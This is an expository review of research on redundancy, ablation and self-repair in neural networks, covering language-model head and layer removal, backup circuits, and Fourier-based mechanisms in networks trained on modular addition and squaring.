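Language models also still work after losing many of their parts. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, deleted attention heads one at a time from a translation model and from BERT, an early language model used mostly to classify text. The half of the translation model that processes the source sentence had 96 heads. Only 8 of them made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when deleted, and 4 of those 8 deletions improved the translations.

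Deleting many heads together did more damage than deleting one. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how strongly the loss depended on each one and removed the least important first. Quality held up until they had removed about 20% of the translation model's heads, or 40% of BERT's. So the model could do without most heads only while most of the others remained.

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in BERT and a similar model, XLNet, in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*. They grouped neurons whose activity was strongly correlated and classed 85% of the neurons as redundant, which is fairly direct evidence of duplication. They could discard at least 92% for a particular task, but that figure also includes neurons with information the task didn't need. They got it by training a new classifier on the remaining neurons, as in the ResNet50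 experiments on random subsets.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) later removed whole layers in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. They looked for the run of consecutive layers that changed the network's state least, deleted it, and briefly fine-tuned the model to repair the damage. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 models kept most of their accuracy until 45 to 55% of their layers were gone, Mistral 7B until about 35%, and Qwen models until about 20%. Beyond those points, accuracy fell abruptly to the level of guessing.

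In *ShortGPT* (preprint 2024, ACL 2025), Men, Xu and colleagues removed layers without fine-tuning. They scored each layer by the cosine similarity between its input and output, a measure later used on vision transformers. Removing 10 of the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 55.0 to 52.2.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied newer models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families. Compared with layers in the first half, layers in the second half added much less to the state, and skipping one had much less effect on later computation. The researchers found no sign that the models used more of their depth on questions that take more steps to answer. When they fitted linear maps from the states of a shallow model to those of a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched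 best. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same computations over more layers, making finer adjustments in each. These adjustments could be averaged estimates of one quantity or successive corrections, and we can't tell which by skipping a layer.

### Multiple choice, reasoning and long tasks

Most of the layer-removal results above come from multiple-choice tests, which don't require a model to write anything. The experimenter compares the probabilities the model gives to the options, so a damaged model still gets full marks if the right option remains the most probable. Small losses in accuracy matter more when a model has to work through a mathematical problem. Suppose that one wrong step spoils the solution, and that removing layers lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%. Over 50 steps, the chance of a correct solution falls from 61% to 22%, although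 a test of single steps would show a loss of only two percentage points.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, found that only the first few layers were critical when they scored models by the likelihood of ready-made answers. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deep layers damaged reasoning and long-range coherence. Men and colleagues also report that removing layers does more harm on generative tasks than on multiple choice.

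The loss on next-word prediction is a finer measure that can reveal the damage even without long outputs. When Gromov and colleagues removed more layers and repaired the model, this loss rose gradually, with no jump where multiple-choice accuracy collapsed. The layers removed before that point had contributed to the model's predictions, but too little to change which option it ranked first.

In *Drop-Then-Recovery*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed layers from models that control robots and then fine-tuned each model, so they measured which layers a model can learn to do without. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and they contain an existing large language model. In one model, OpenVLA-OFT, removing every other language layer raised the success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, from 95.0% to 98.3%. Keeping only the first and last language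 layers still gave 95.1%. Removing half of the vision layers lowered the success rate to 83.9%.

The language layers seem to matter more on harder tasks. Another model, π0.5, succeeded on 97.2% of the LIBERO tasks that test handling of different objects after 17 of its 18 language layers were removed, compared with 95.0% when intact. On the long tasks, its success rate fell from 82.0% to 75.0%. On a real robot that sorts parcels, removing 9 layers made little difference, but removing 16 lowered success from 63% to 55% in one layout and from 75% to 67% in another. In the second layout, the model without those 16 layers had a success rate of only 35% under green light, though that test had just 20 grasps. Sun and colleagues suggest that the standard tasks hardly test language understanding because their instructions are short and formulaic. If so, the removable layers are unused capacity for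 these tasks but might be essential for others.

Their results also show that a layer can matter without changing the state much. They ranked layers by multiplying what each one adds to the state by the gradient of the loss (the product F · g from the work on iterative inference) and averaging the size of the result. When they removed 16 of π0.5's 18 language layers, the success rate was 92.2% with this ranking and 81.9% with the cosine measure.

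### How self-repair works

Ablation measures a part's role fairly only if the rest of the network behaves as before, and in language models it often doesn't. Researchers can detect this by comparing the part's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the part adds to an answer's logit through the residual sum. The total effect is how far the logit falls when researchers ablate the part and let all later layers recompute. If a head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6, later parts must contribute 1.4 more after the ablation than before.

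McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, made this comparison while a language model recalled facts. They measured what each layer added to the logit of the model's top answer, ablated one attention layer, and measured the contributions again. Another attention layer often made up for part of the loss, which they called the Hydra effect. Ablating a layer affected only a small number of later layers.

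In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had already found individual heads that behave this way in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 144 heads. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". Three heads, which they call name movers, attend to "Anna" and raise its logit. When the researchers replaced all three heads' outputs with average values, the logit lead of "Anna" over "Tom" shrank by only about 5%. Other heads that had contributed little in the intact network had started to copy the name.

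Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes self-repair, because it trains a network to work with missing units. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

### Backups, rescaling and lifted suppression

When deleting a head does less damage than expected, the cause can be normalisation rather than a backup taking over. Most transformers divide the final state by a measure of its size before computing logits. Suppose the right answer leads by 8, and one head supplies 2 of that. Deleting the head leaves 6. If the deletion also shrinks the state by 10%, the network divides by a smaller number and the lead becomes 6 / 0.9, or about 6.7. The lead has fallen by 1.3 instead of 2, although every other part works exactly as before.

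Another possibility is that a later part of the model had been lowering the answer's logit. Suppose the head adds 2 to that logit and some later neurons respond by subtracting 1. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 1. A backup that starts to contribute 1 would produce the same drop. The two explanations differ in the intact network, where the backup contributes about 0 and the suppressing neurons contribute −1. Deleting only the backup would therefore change little, while deleting only the suppressing neurons would raise the logit.

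In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models, using ordinary training text instead of a narrow task. Self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for the missing head, was common but usually incomplete. It varied so much between prompts that it sometimes overcompensated. Changes in the final normalisation could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect. Small groups of neurons also restored some of the effect by ceasing to erase the answer, a mechanism the paper calls anti-erasure.

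McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers a word's logit when earlier layers predict the word and it has already appeared in the text. This keeps the model from copying too confidently. Ablating the heads that predicted the word leaves this head with nothing to suppress. The researchers estimate that this mechanism accounts for 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar effect on a larger scale, where late MLP layers lowered the logit of the model's top answer.

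Suppression inside the ablated part can also make the results misleading. If one head in a layer adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 2, ablating the layer lowers the logit by only 1. It would be wrong to conclude from this small drop that the layer is unimportant or that other layers compensated for it.

These distinctions matter for the comparison with ensembles because true backups are spare parts, whereas suppression is closer to correction, with the later part responding to what earlier parts have done. Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain self-repair by the same iterative inference that Jastrzębski and colleagues found in image networks. On this account, if an earlier layer leaves a larger error, later layers have more to correct, so the network can repair itself even if no part has learned to act as a backup.

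### Single heads and groups of heads

Even without self-repair, ablating one part at a time can understate its role. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, give an example from models that answer questions about images. They showed the models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the pictured object was or what colour such objects usually are. They analysed only pictures for which the model got both questions right.

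To find the heads responsible for answering "red" to the second question, they copied each head's output from one question to the other and measured how far the answer moved. In each of five models, between 8 and 24 heads stood out as promoting the answer that the question called for. They then set the outputs of these heads to zero, singly and together, and counted how often the answer changed from the usual colour to the one in the picture:

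| Model | Heads in the group | Most damaging single head | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 41.1% | 84.9% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 9.4% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 26.2% | 75.0% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 58.7% | 95.9% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 18.1% | 88.7% |

For 85.5% of the answers that the whole group of heads changed in Qwen-VL 7B, no single head could change the answer alone. An experimenter who tested heads one by one would have concluded that hardly any mattered. In PaliGemma 3B the proportion was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Apparent redundancy therefore differs greatly between models that do the same task.

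Addition alone could explain many of the unchanged answers that Lietzow and colleagues describe as compensated, as in the earlier example of two parts that each added 2 to a logit. Deleting a single head still reduced the right answer's lead by between 0.2 and 1.7 logits, which may be too little to change the answer even if no other head compensates. Comparing the sum of the losses from single deletions with the loss from deleting the whole group would show whether self-repair also contributes.

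Removing the 21 heads from Qwen-VL 7B changed only 2.4% of its answers about the colour in the picture, so the damage was specific and not a general breakdown from losing that many heads at once. The same heads are therefore dispensable for one question about an image and necessary for another.

### Many circuits for one task

If several parts of a network can do the same job, more than one circuit may correctly explain a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to examine completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 got every answer right. They found an average of 536 ways to interpret each of these circuits as a combination of logic gates.

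When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, presumably because it had less spare capacity. They found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

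Circuit counts exaggerate the number of backups, because the circuits may overlap almost entirely. If a circuit works with or without each of ten harmless connections, it counts as 2¹⁰, or 1,024, circuits. Removing one connection they all need would disable all of them.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a pattern of this kind in language models. Their main task was copying. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to produce D. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and drew the words from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, plus a mixed condition. With three datasets per condition, they extracted 75 circuits.

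The ACDC method tests one connection in a model at a time. It replaces the signal on that connection with the signal from a corrupted text, in which random words replace the second occurrence of a repeated sequence A B C. If the model's output hardly changes, ACDC removes the connection. The connections that remain form the circuit. Suppose connections P and Q can each do the same job. If ACDC tests P first, it removes P because Q still works, and then has to keep Q. If small differences in the data make the output change enough when P is tested, ACDC keeps P and may remove Q instead. The method can therefore return different circuits for the same computation, and it tends to leave out backups.

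In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits extracted from the same frequency band. Yet on another dataset from the same band, a circuit's accuracy was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on its original data. Circuits also worked well on other bands, though in the largest model those from common words reached only 72% on rare ones. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results. The same tests did detect a difference in a synthetic task where the researchers knew that a model used different parts for two rules.

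This evidence does not show that the models had complete spare circuits. When Bayat Makou and colleagues corrupted one circuit's connections and left all other connections intact, accuracy fell to 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits and to no more than 0.44% for the other six. Any of the circuits could serve equally well to explain how the model copies, but removing one also removed much of what the others needed to work.

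The result also depends on whether a test keeps whole components or individual connections. When the researchers kept every outgoing connection of each component in the shared core, not just those ACDC had selected, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. A test that keeps whole heads can therefore make a circuit look sufficient when much of its accuracy depends on unselected connections.

### The search for a backup circuit

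Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a backup more directly. They studied whether a model predicts a noun for a person or a thing. For example, a word like "engineer" fits after "The bridge was inspected by the", while a word like "storm" fits after "The bridge was flooded by the". For each of four models, they compared the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people with that of a similar number of nouns for things.

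The researchers measured a circuit's faithfulness by running the model on the "flooded" sentence while giving the circuit's connections their signals from the "inspected" sentence. A score of 1 means this fully restores the preference for people, and 0 means it has no effect. The smallest circuits to reach 0.85 contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Corrupting the 20 highest-ranked connections in these circuits reduced the score to 0.056 or less, while no other set of 20 that the researchers tried reduced it below 0.58.

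They then removed either the 20 connections or the entire circuit and searched the rest of the network for another one. The table gives the highest faithfulness that they found:

| Model | All other connections intact, top 20 corrupted | Best new circuit, top 20 removed | Best new circuit, whole circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.0002 |
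| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.00003 |

Punzo and colleagues conclude that there was no strong compact backup. But searching for one after removing 20 connections adds little evidence beyond the ablation itself. All the remaining connections together had already scored almost nothing, so a subset of them was unlikely to do much better.

This is consistent with the copying results, because the two studies searched for circuits differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each new search with every connection available, so it could find the shared core again. Punzo and colleagues removed the first circuit before searching again. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed a circuit, the model also failed. Both sets of results fit a network with one indispensable core and some interchangeable connections around it.

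The studies differ in how stable the circuits were. In the animacy study, circuits from repeated searches shared between 80% and 100% of their combined connections. For copying, the average ranged from 79% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest. The search methods may explain part of this gap. Punzo and colleagues used EAP-IG, which estimates from gradients how much each connection matters and ranks them all at once. Two interchangeable connections would get similar scores, so EAP-IG would tend to keep or drop both, whereas ACDC would keep one and drop the other. The data also differed, since the animacy searches sampled sentences from one pool built on a single template, while the copying searches used a fresh set of words each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG on copying, but in the larger models, its circuits recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy when they were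 the same size as the ACDC circuits. Nobody has run both methods on the animacy task, so the cause of the gap is unknown.

The animacy search could also have missed backups that share a connection with the main circuit. In all four models, the link from the input to the first block of neurons ranked among the most important. If a backup also relied on this link, removing it would disable both the backup and the main circuit. A fairer test would leave such shared links in place and remove only the later connections specific to the main circuit.

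The ablation method may also matter. Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with averages, which removed the information about which name to copy. Punzo and colleagues replaced signals from the "inspected" sentence with signals from the "flooded" one, which actively favour a thing. A backup that responds when a signal is missing might not respond to a false one, or the false signal might outweigh it.

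Punzo and colleagues caution that their method could have missed a more widely distributed backup. There is also evidence that their circuits don't contain everything the models use to handle animacy. When the researchers changed both the opening of the sentence and the kind of word that completes it, the original circuits were right only 5 to 52% of the time, compared with 84 to 94% for the full models. Other parts of the models must have handled the changed sentences, even though they couldn't replace the circuits on the original ones.

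Even if circuits are interchangeable, averaging over them may not reduce error. In the copying study, leaving out the smallest model, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93% of examples. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree this way on 82% of examples even if their errors were unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so the figures don't settle whether the circuits fail on the same examples. Many of the failures also come from cutting the circuits out, since the intact models above the smallest size were right at least 92.9% of the time. Averaging the extracted circuits might only undo some of that damage.

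## Taking apart networks trained on arithmetic

Researchers studying a circuit in a language model can't be sure they have found every part that matters. They can be much more certain with a small network trained on simple arithmetic, usually modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and has to give the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2.

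### Adding angles

Networks trained to add numbers modulo p often place the numbers around a circle. At frequency k, the number a gets the angle 2πka/p, so counting from 0 to p goes around the circle k times. With p = 7, neighbouring numbers are 51° apart at frequency 1 and 103° apart at frequency 2. Adding a and b then corresponds to adding their angles, and sums that differ by p land on the same point, as they should because they have the same remainder.

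The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and it can add two angles x and y with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This is 1 for the right answer and, when p is a prime number, less than 1 for every other answer. The score is a weighted sum of the cosine and sine of the added angle, so the last layer can compute it directly. The network does all this at several frequencies in parallel, and the logit of c is roughly the sum of the scores:

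logit(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

With p = 7 there are only three different frequencies, because 4, 5 and 6 give the same scores as 3, 2 and 1. The table shows the score of the right answer, the scores of wrong answers one, two or three steps away from it in either direction, and how far the right answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong answer.

| Frequencies used | Right answer | 1 step away | 2 steps away | 3 steps away | Lead |
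|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.377 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | 0.377 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.377 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.401 | −1.123 | −0.277 | 1.599 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Three copies of 1 | 3 | 1.870 | −0.668 | −2.703 | 1.130 |

Any one of the three frequencies is enough to pick the right answer for every pair of numbers, so any two are redundant if we measure only accuracy. An experimenter who removed the frequencies one at a time would see no mistakes until all three were gone.

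The frequencies are complementary if we look at the lead instead, which rises from 0.377 with one frequency to 1.599 with two and 3.5 with three. Two copies of frequency 1 would give a lead of only 0.753 and three would give 1.130, and it would take more than nine copies to match the three different frequencies. When the scores are converted into probabilities, the right answer gets a probability of 31% with one frequency, 59% with two and 85% with three, compared with 46% for two copies of frequency 1 and 59% for three.

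The lead grows so quickly because each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers. Frequency 1 gives high scores to the nearest neighbours of the right answer, while frequency 3 gives them its lowest scores. Across the six wrong answers, the scores from any two frequencies have a correlation of −0.5. With r = −0.5 and M = 3, the variance formula for averages gives exactly zero, so all the wrong answers end up with the same score, −0.5. In this respect the frequencies resemble an ensemble whose members make different errors, although they are parts of one network and are trained together.

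A larger lead is useful because a real network computes the cosines imprecisely. If each part adds independent noise of the same size to the lead, three parts have √3, or about 1.73, times as much noise as one. Three copies of the same part triple the lead, so it grows by a factor of 1.73 relative to the noise, which is the ordinary benefit of averaging. Three different frequencies multiply the lead by 9.3, or by 5.4 relative to the noise.

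### Five frequencies in a trained transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out this method from the weights of a small one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, trained on addition modulo 113. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to see how the weights and activity varied with the input numbers. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were prominent in the weights that encode the inputs, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

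They then removed frequencies from the logits. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing any other did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the remainder had been slightly interfering with the answer. Separately, they deleted the ten directions in the neurons' activity from which the output weights read the cosines and sines of the five frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

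The frequencies were therefore not spare copies of one another, even though one is enough in exact arithmetic. With p = 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a lead of only 0.0015. At frequency 14, for instance, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. Frequency 35 gives the same answer −0.990, which removes it from contention. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would lead by 2.41, while five copies of a single frequency would give less than 0.008. (The trained network's weights are somewhat unequal.)

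When Neel Nanda and colleagues removed the residual connection around the neurons, the loss nearly quadrupled from 0.00000024, but accuracy did not change.

Two of the attention heads look like duplicates but are complementary. They write almost identical information for any number they attend to, but one attends more to input a when the other attends more to input b. Their attention to each number therefore adds up to a constant. Together they strengthen the signal from both inputs evenly, whereas either head alone would favour one input.

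Four more networks, trained the same way from different random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies, and these differed between networks. Averaging the logits of two such networks would therefore combine more frequencies than either uses alone, and could increase the lead as adding frequencies within one network does.

### Competition during training

The transformer learned two ways to add, one after the other. It was trained on only 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and had memorised them after about 1,400 passes through the data. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around the 10,000th pass, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

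The circles had been developing throughout the delay. Neel Nanda and colleagues tracked them by removing the five key frequencies at different points in training and measuring the loss on the training pairs. At first, the removal barely raised the loss, because the network could answer from memory. Later removals raised it by increasing amounts, while the intact network's training loss stayed flat. So for part of the delay, the network had two structurally different ways to answer the same questions, which biologists call degeneracy, although only the circles worked on new pairs.

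This overlap did not last. Training included weight decay, which keeps shrinking all weights, so a weight persists only if the learning signal keeps restoring it. The circles needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did, and the memorised answers faded between about the 9,400th and 14,000th pass. Over the same period, the network also came to rely on fewer frequencies. The sixth frequency in the input weights may be left over from this process.

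The number of frequencies that survive depends on the type of network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier results in which one-layer transformers used far fewer frequencies than one-layer networks without attention, which used about p/2, or practically all of them. It also cites a proof that this latter kind of solution maximises the margin, which is the lead over the best wrong answer. The p = 7 example helps explain why. If the frequencies' weights must add up to 1, a single frequency gives a margin of 0.377, while three with equal weights give 1.167. This makes it harder to explain why transformers use only a handful.

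### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks can use circles in two ways. In the Clock, the network adds angles. In the Pizza, it averages the positions of a and b, which gives a point inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 4 and of 2 and 3 lie on the same line through the centre, because both pairs add up to 5. The network can therefore find the sum from the line the midpoint is on, as if the face were cut into thin slices.

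The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. In the formula, each score has an extra factor that depends on the difference between a and b:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

In one of Zhong and colleagues' networks, with p = 59, the three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. When a and b differ by 26, the extra factor is 0.03 at frequency 17, so that circle hardly distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones. The factor is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44, so those two circles can still distinguish it.

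Zhong and colleagues tested how much the circles depended on each other by deleting all but one from the network's input encoding. The remaining circle gave the right answer for only 32.8% of pairs. Three circles gave 91.4%, and a footnote reports 99.7% for the three main ones. They describe this as error correction through ensembling. The description fits better here than for most single networks, because each circle attempts the whole task, different circles fail on different pairs, and the combined result is much more accurate than one circle. Adding the circles' scores also works better than an equal vote would, because a circle contributes little to the sum on pairs where it fails.

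The same network had three more circles, each of which worked best on the pairs where one of the main circles did worst. On their own they got only 16.7% of pairs right. The network was always right with all six circles, so if the main three already gave 99.7%, the extra three could be removed with almost no loss of accuracy. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles formed early in training to compensate for the main ones' weaknesses and then shrank through weight decay.

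The claim that the Clock and the Pizza are different mechanisms has run into trouble. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at each neuron's weighted sum before rectification. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza, this was close to one cosine wave in a plus another in b:

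cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + φ)

The phase φ, which sets where the waves peak, varies from neuron to neuron. In both networks, two numbers per input pair accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group. These numbers were the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, apart from a factor of two. Neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which had been thought to occur only in the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

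Their evidence concerns the inputs to the neurons, but Zhong and colleagues also found a difference in the logits. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85 on a scale where 0 means the right answer's logit depends only on a − b, and 1 means a − b has no influence. A shared representation at the first step does not by itself explain this gap. If the reply is correct, though, the parallel circles in these networks are a weaker example of degeneracy than they first seemed, because they all use the same method at different frequencies.

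The two-number result also shows that parts can be redundant by one measure only. Before rectification, almost every neuron in a group is a combination of any two others with different phases. Because their phases differ, rectification cuts their waves in different places. Each neuron therefore passes on something that the others don't, and the next layer needs a mixture of them to build the answer.

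All of this applies only to networks that arrange numbers in circles. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained successfully, only 34% passed a strict test for circular encodings, and among networks with two to four layers, between 6% and 12% did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and it is less clear how they add.

### The same algorithm in more or fewer neurons

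Two networks can use the same frequencies in the same way and still differ in how many neurons do the work. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, made this comparison with p = 31 and 256 neurons in the layer they studied. They measured the total strength a of each neuron's outgoing weights and computed an effective number of neurons:

(sum of a)² / (sum of a²)

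Four neurons of equal strength count as 4. If their strengths are 3, 1, 0 and 0, they count as 16/10, or 1.6.

Ordinary training with Adam, a widely used method for updating weights, gave an effective number of about 154, and about 84 of the 256 neurons were nearly unused. The researchers then changed only the learning signals, rescaling them before each update so that every neuron received one of the same strength. The effective number rose to 254. The network still added angles on circles, but its accuracy on new pairs fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. Spreading the computation over more neurons therefore did not improve accuracy the way averaging can.

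Which network looks more redundant depends on the order in which neurons are deleted. Sager and colleagues deleted them in three orders: at random, by outgoing weight with the strongest first, and by choosing at each step the neuron whose removal would hurt accuracy most. They summarised the first two tests with a tolerance score, the average accuracy as the deleted share goes from 0 to 80%. They also pruned the networks, looking for neurons they could remove with little harm.

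| Test | Concentrated network | Distributed network |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, tolerance | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Strongest first, tolerance | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Most damaging first, neurons deleted before accuracy fell below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Weakest first, share deleted with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Greedy pruning to 90% accuracy, neurons deleted | 191 | 160 |

The distributed network did better in all three deletion tests because its computation was spread across neurons, with none doing a large share. The concentrated network did better under pruning because many of its neurons contributed almost nothing. Neither the deletion scores nor the pruning score depends on whether any two neurons do the same thing.

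The spare neurons appeared during the delay before grokking. When the network had just memorised the training pairs, the outgoing weights were almost equally strong across the layer. By the time it could handle new pairs, the effective number of neurons had dropped to 59–67% of the layer. Sager and colleagues trace this to weight decay, which the version of Adam they used applies through the learning signal. A neuron that receives a weak signal can't offset the constant shrinking and fades out. In a simplified model, ordinary training makes each unit grow in proportion to its current size, so one that starts twice as large as another stays twice as large. With equal learning signals, both grow by the same amount, and the initial difference matters less as they grow.

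The same effect appeared in a language model with 30 million parameters. About 24% of its neurons were nearly unused with this form of weight decay, compared with 0.9% when the decay was separate from the learning signal. The number of removable neurons therefore depends partly on the training method, and it may differ widely between two networks with the same abilities.

A neuron that is unused in one task may still be useful for learning another. After training on addition, the concentrated network learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data. The distributed network took 1,540, about as many as a new network (1,410). Removing the nearly unused neurons from the concentrated network before it learned subtraction increased the number of passes from 652 to 1,204 in a matched set of runs. Multiplication doesn't use the same circles, and both networks learned it more slowly than a new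 one did.

### Networks that square a number

In modular addition, each frequency makes a different contribution. Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, proposed that the parts of a wide network trained on another simple task are much closer to an ensemble, because they all estimate the same quantity. Liu and Tegmark trained networks with one hidden layer of N neurons to compute the square of a number x between −2 and 2, and measured how the squared error fell as N increased.

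If the neurons are rectified, approximation theory predicts that the squared error will fall rapidly as the network widens. The graph of such a network's output is made of straight segments, and more neurons allow more segments. If each segment has length h, the gap between the graph and the target curve is proportional to h², so the squared error is proportional to h⁴. Since h shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of neurons, the squared error should fall as N⁻⁴, and doubling the width should divide it by 16.

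Liu and Tegmark trained 1,000 networks at each of several widths N between 10 and 50 and took the median error. With rectified neurons, the error fell as N⁻⁴ at first but soon only as N⁻¹, which means doubling the width halves it. With SiLU neurons, which use a smooth version of the rectified function, the error fell as N⁻¹ throughout.

Averaging independent estimates should give an exponent of −1, so Liu and Tegmark looked for parts of the network that might be producing such estimates. In the best networks with only two neurons, both neurons had the same outgoing weight and the same constant, but their incoming weights had opposite signs, so the pair gave the same output for x and −x, as squaring does. Not every two-neuron network reached this solution, and Liu and Tegmark called those that did lottery tickets, after the pruning hypothesis. They saw the same symmetry in a network with 10,000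 neurons, which had neurons at matching positive and negative weights.

Their explanation is that a wide network contains n such tickets, with n proportional to N, and that the last layer averages them. If the tickets' errors are uncorrelated and their squared errors are e₁ to eₙ, the best weighted average has squared error

1 / (1/e₁ + 1/e₂ + … + 1/eₙ)

Liu and Tegmark tested this by comparing wide networks with pairs of networks half as wide. The formula predicts that an ensemble of two narrower networks with errors L₁ and L₂ will have an error of 1/(1/L₁ + 1/L₂). A network with two neurons had a much lower error than the formula predicted for a pair of single neurons, and a network with four had a slightly lower error than predicted for two pairs. The neurons in these small networks must have interacted in a way that averaging can't reproduce. At widths of 20 and 40, the errors matched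 the prediction, so they concluded that nearly all the benefit of extra width came from ensembling.

This is weaker support than it seems. They put the errors into a formula that assumes the errors are uncorrelated, rather than averaging the outputs of any networks. If L₁ and L₂ are equal, the formula predicts half of L₁, but any error proportional to N⁻¹ also halves when the width doubles, whatever its cause. The match in the full spread of errors across 1,000 networks adds some support, but a better test would be to average the outputs of two 20-neuron networks and compare the result with a 40-neuron network.

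Their own attempt to separate the tickets also creates a problem for the explanation. They paired up symmetric neurons in trained networks and compared the pairs' errors. In the networks with 10, 30 and 50 neurons, most pairs were good at squaring, but their errors were highly correlated, usually small near x = 0 and x = ±1.6 and large elsewhere. These networks seemed to have only one, two and three independent tickets, respectively. Going from 10 neurons to 50 should then divide the error by about three, not by five. In a network with 1,000 neurons, about half of the pairs were useless.

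The N⁻¹ pattern didn't appear for every function either. It held well for x³, but for x⁴ and several others the error seemed to level off as width increased, and in some cases it rose slightly. Liu and Tegmark suggest that the tickets may share a systematic error in these cases, which averaging would not remove. In a note added to the paper, they call the theory "questionable" but stand by the measurements. So the slow fall in error is well established for squaring, but averaging over tickets remains one possible cause.

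### Addition in a language model

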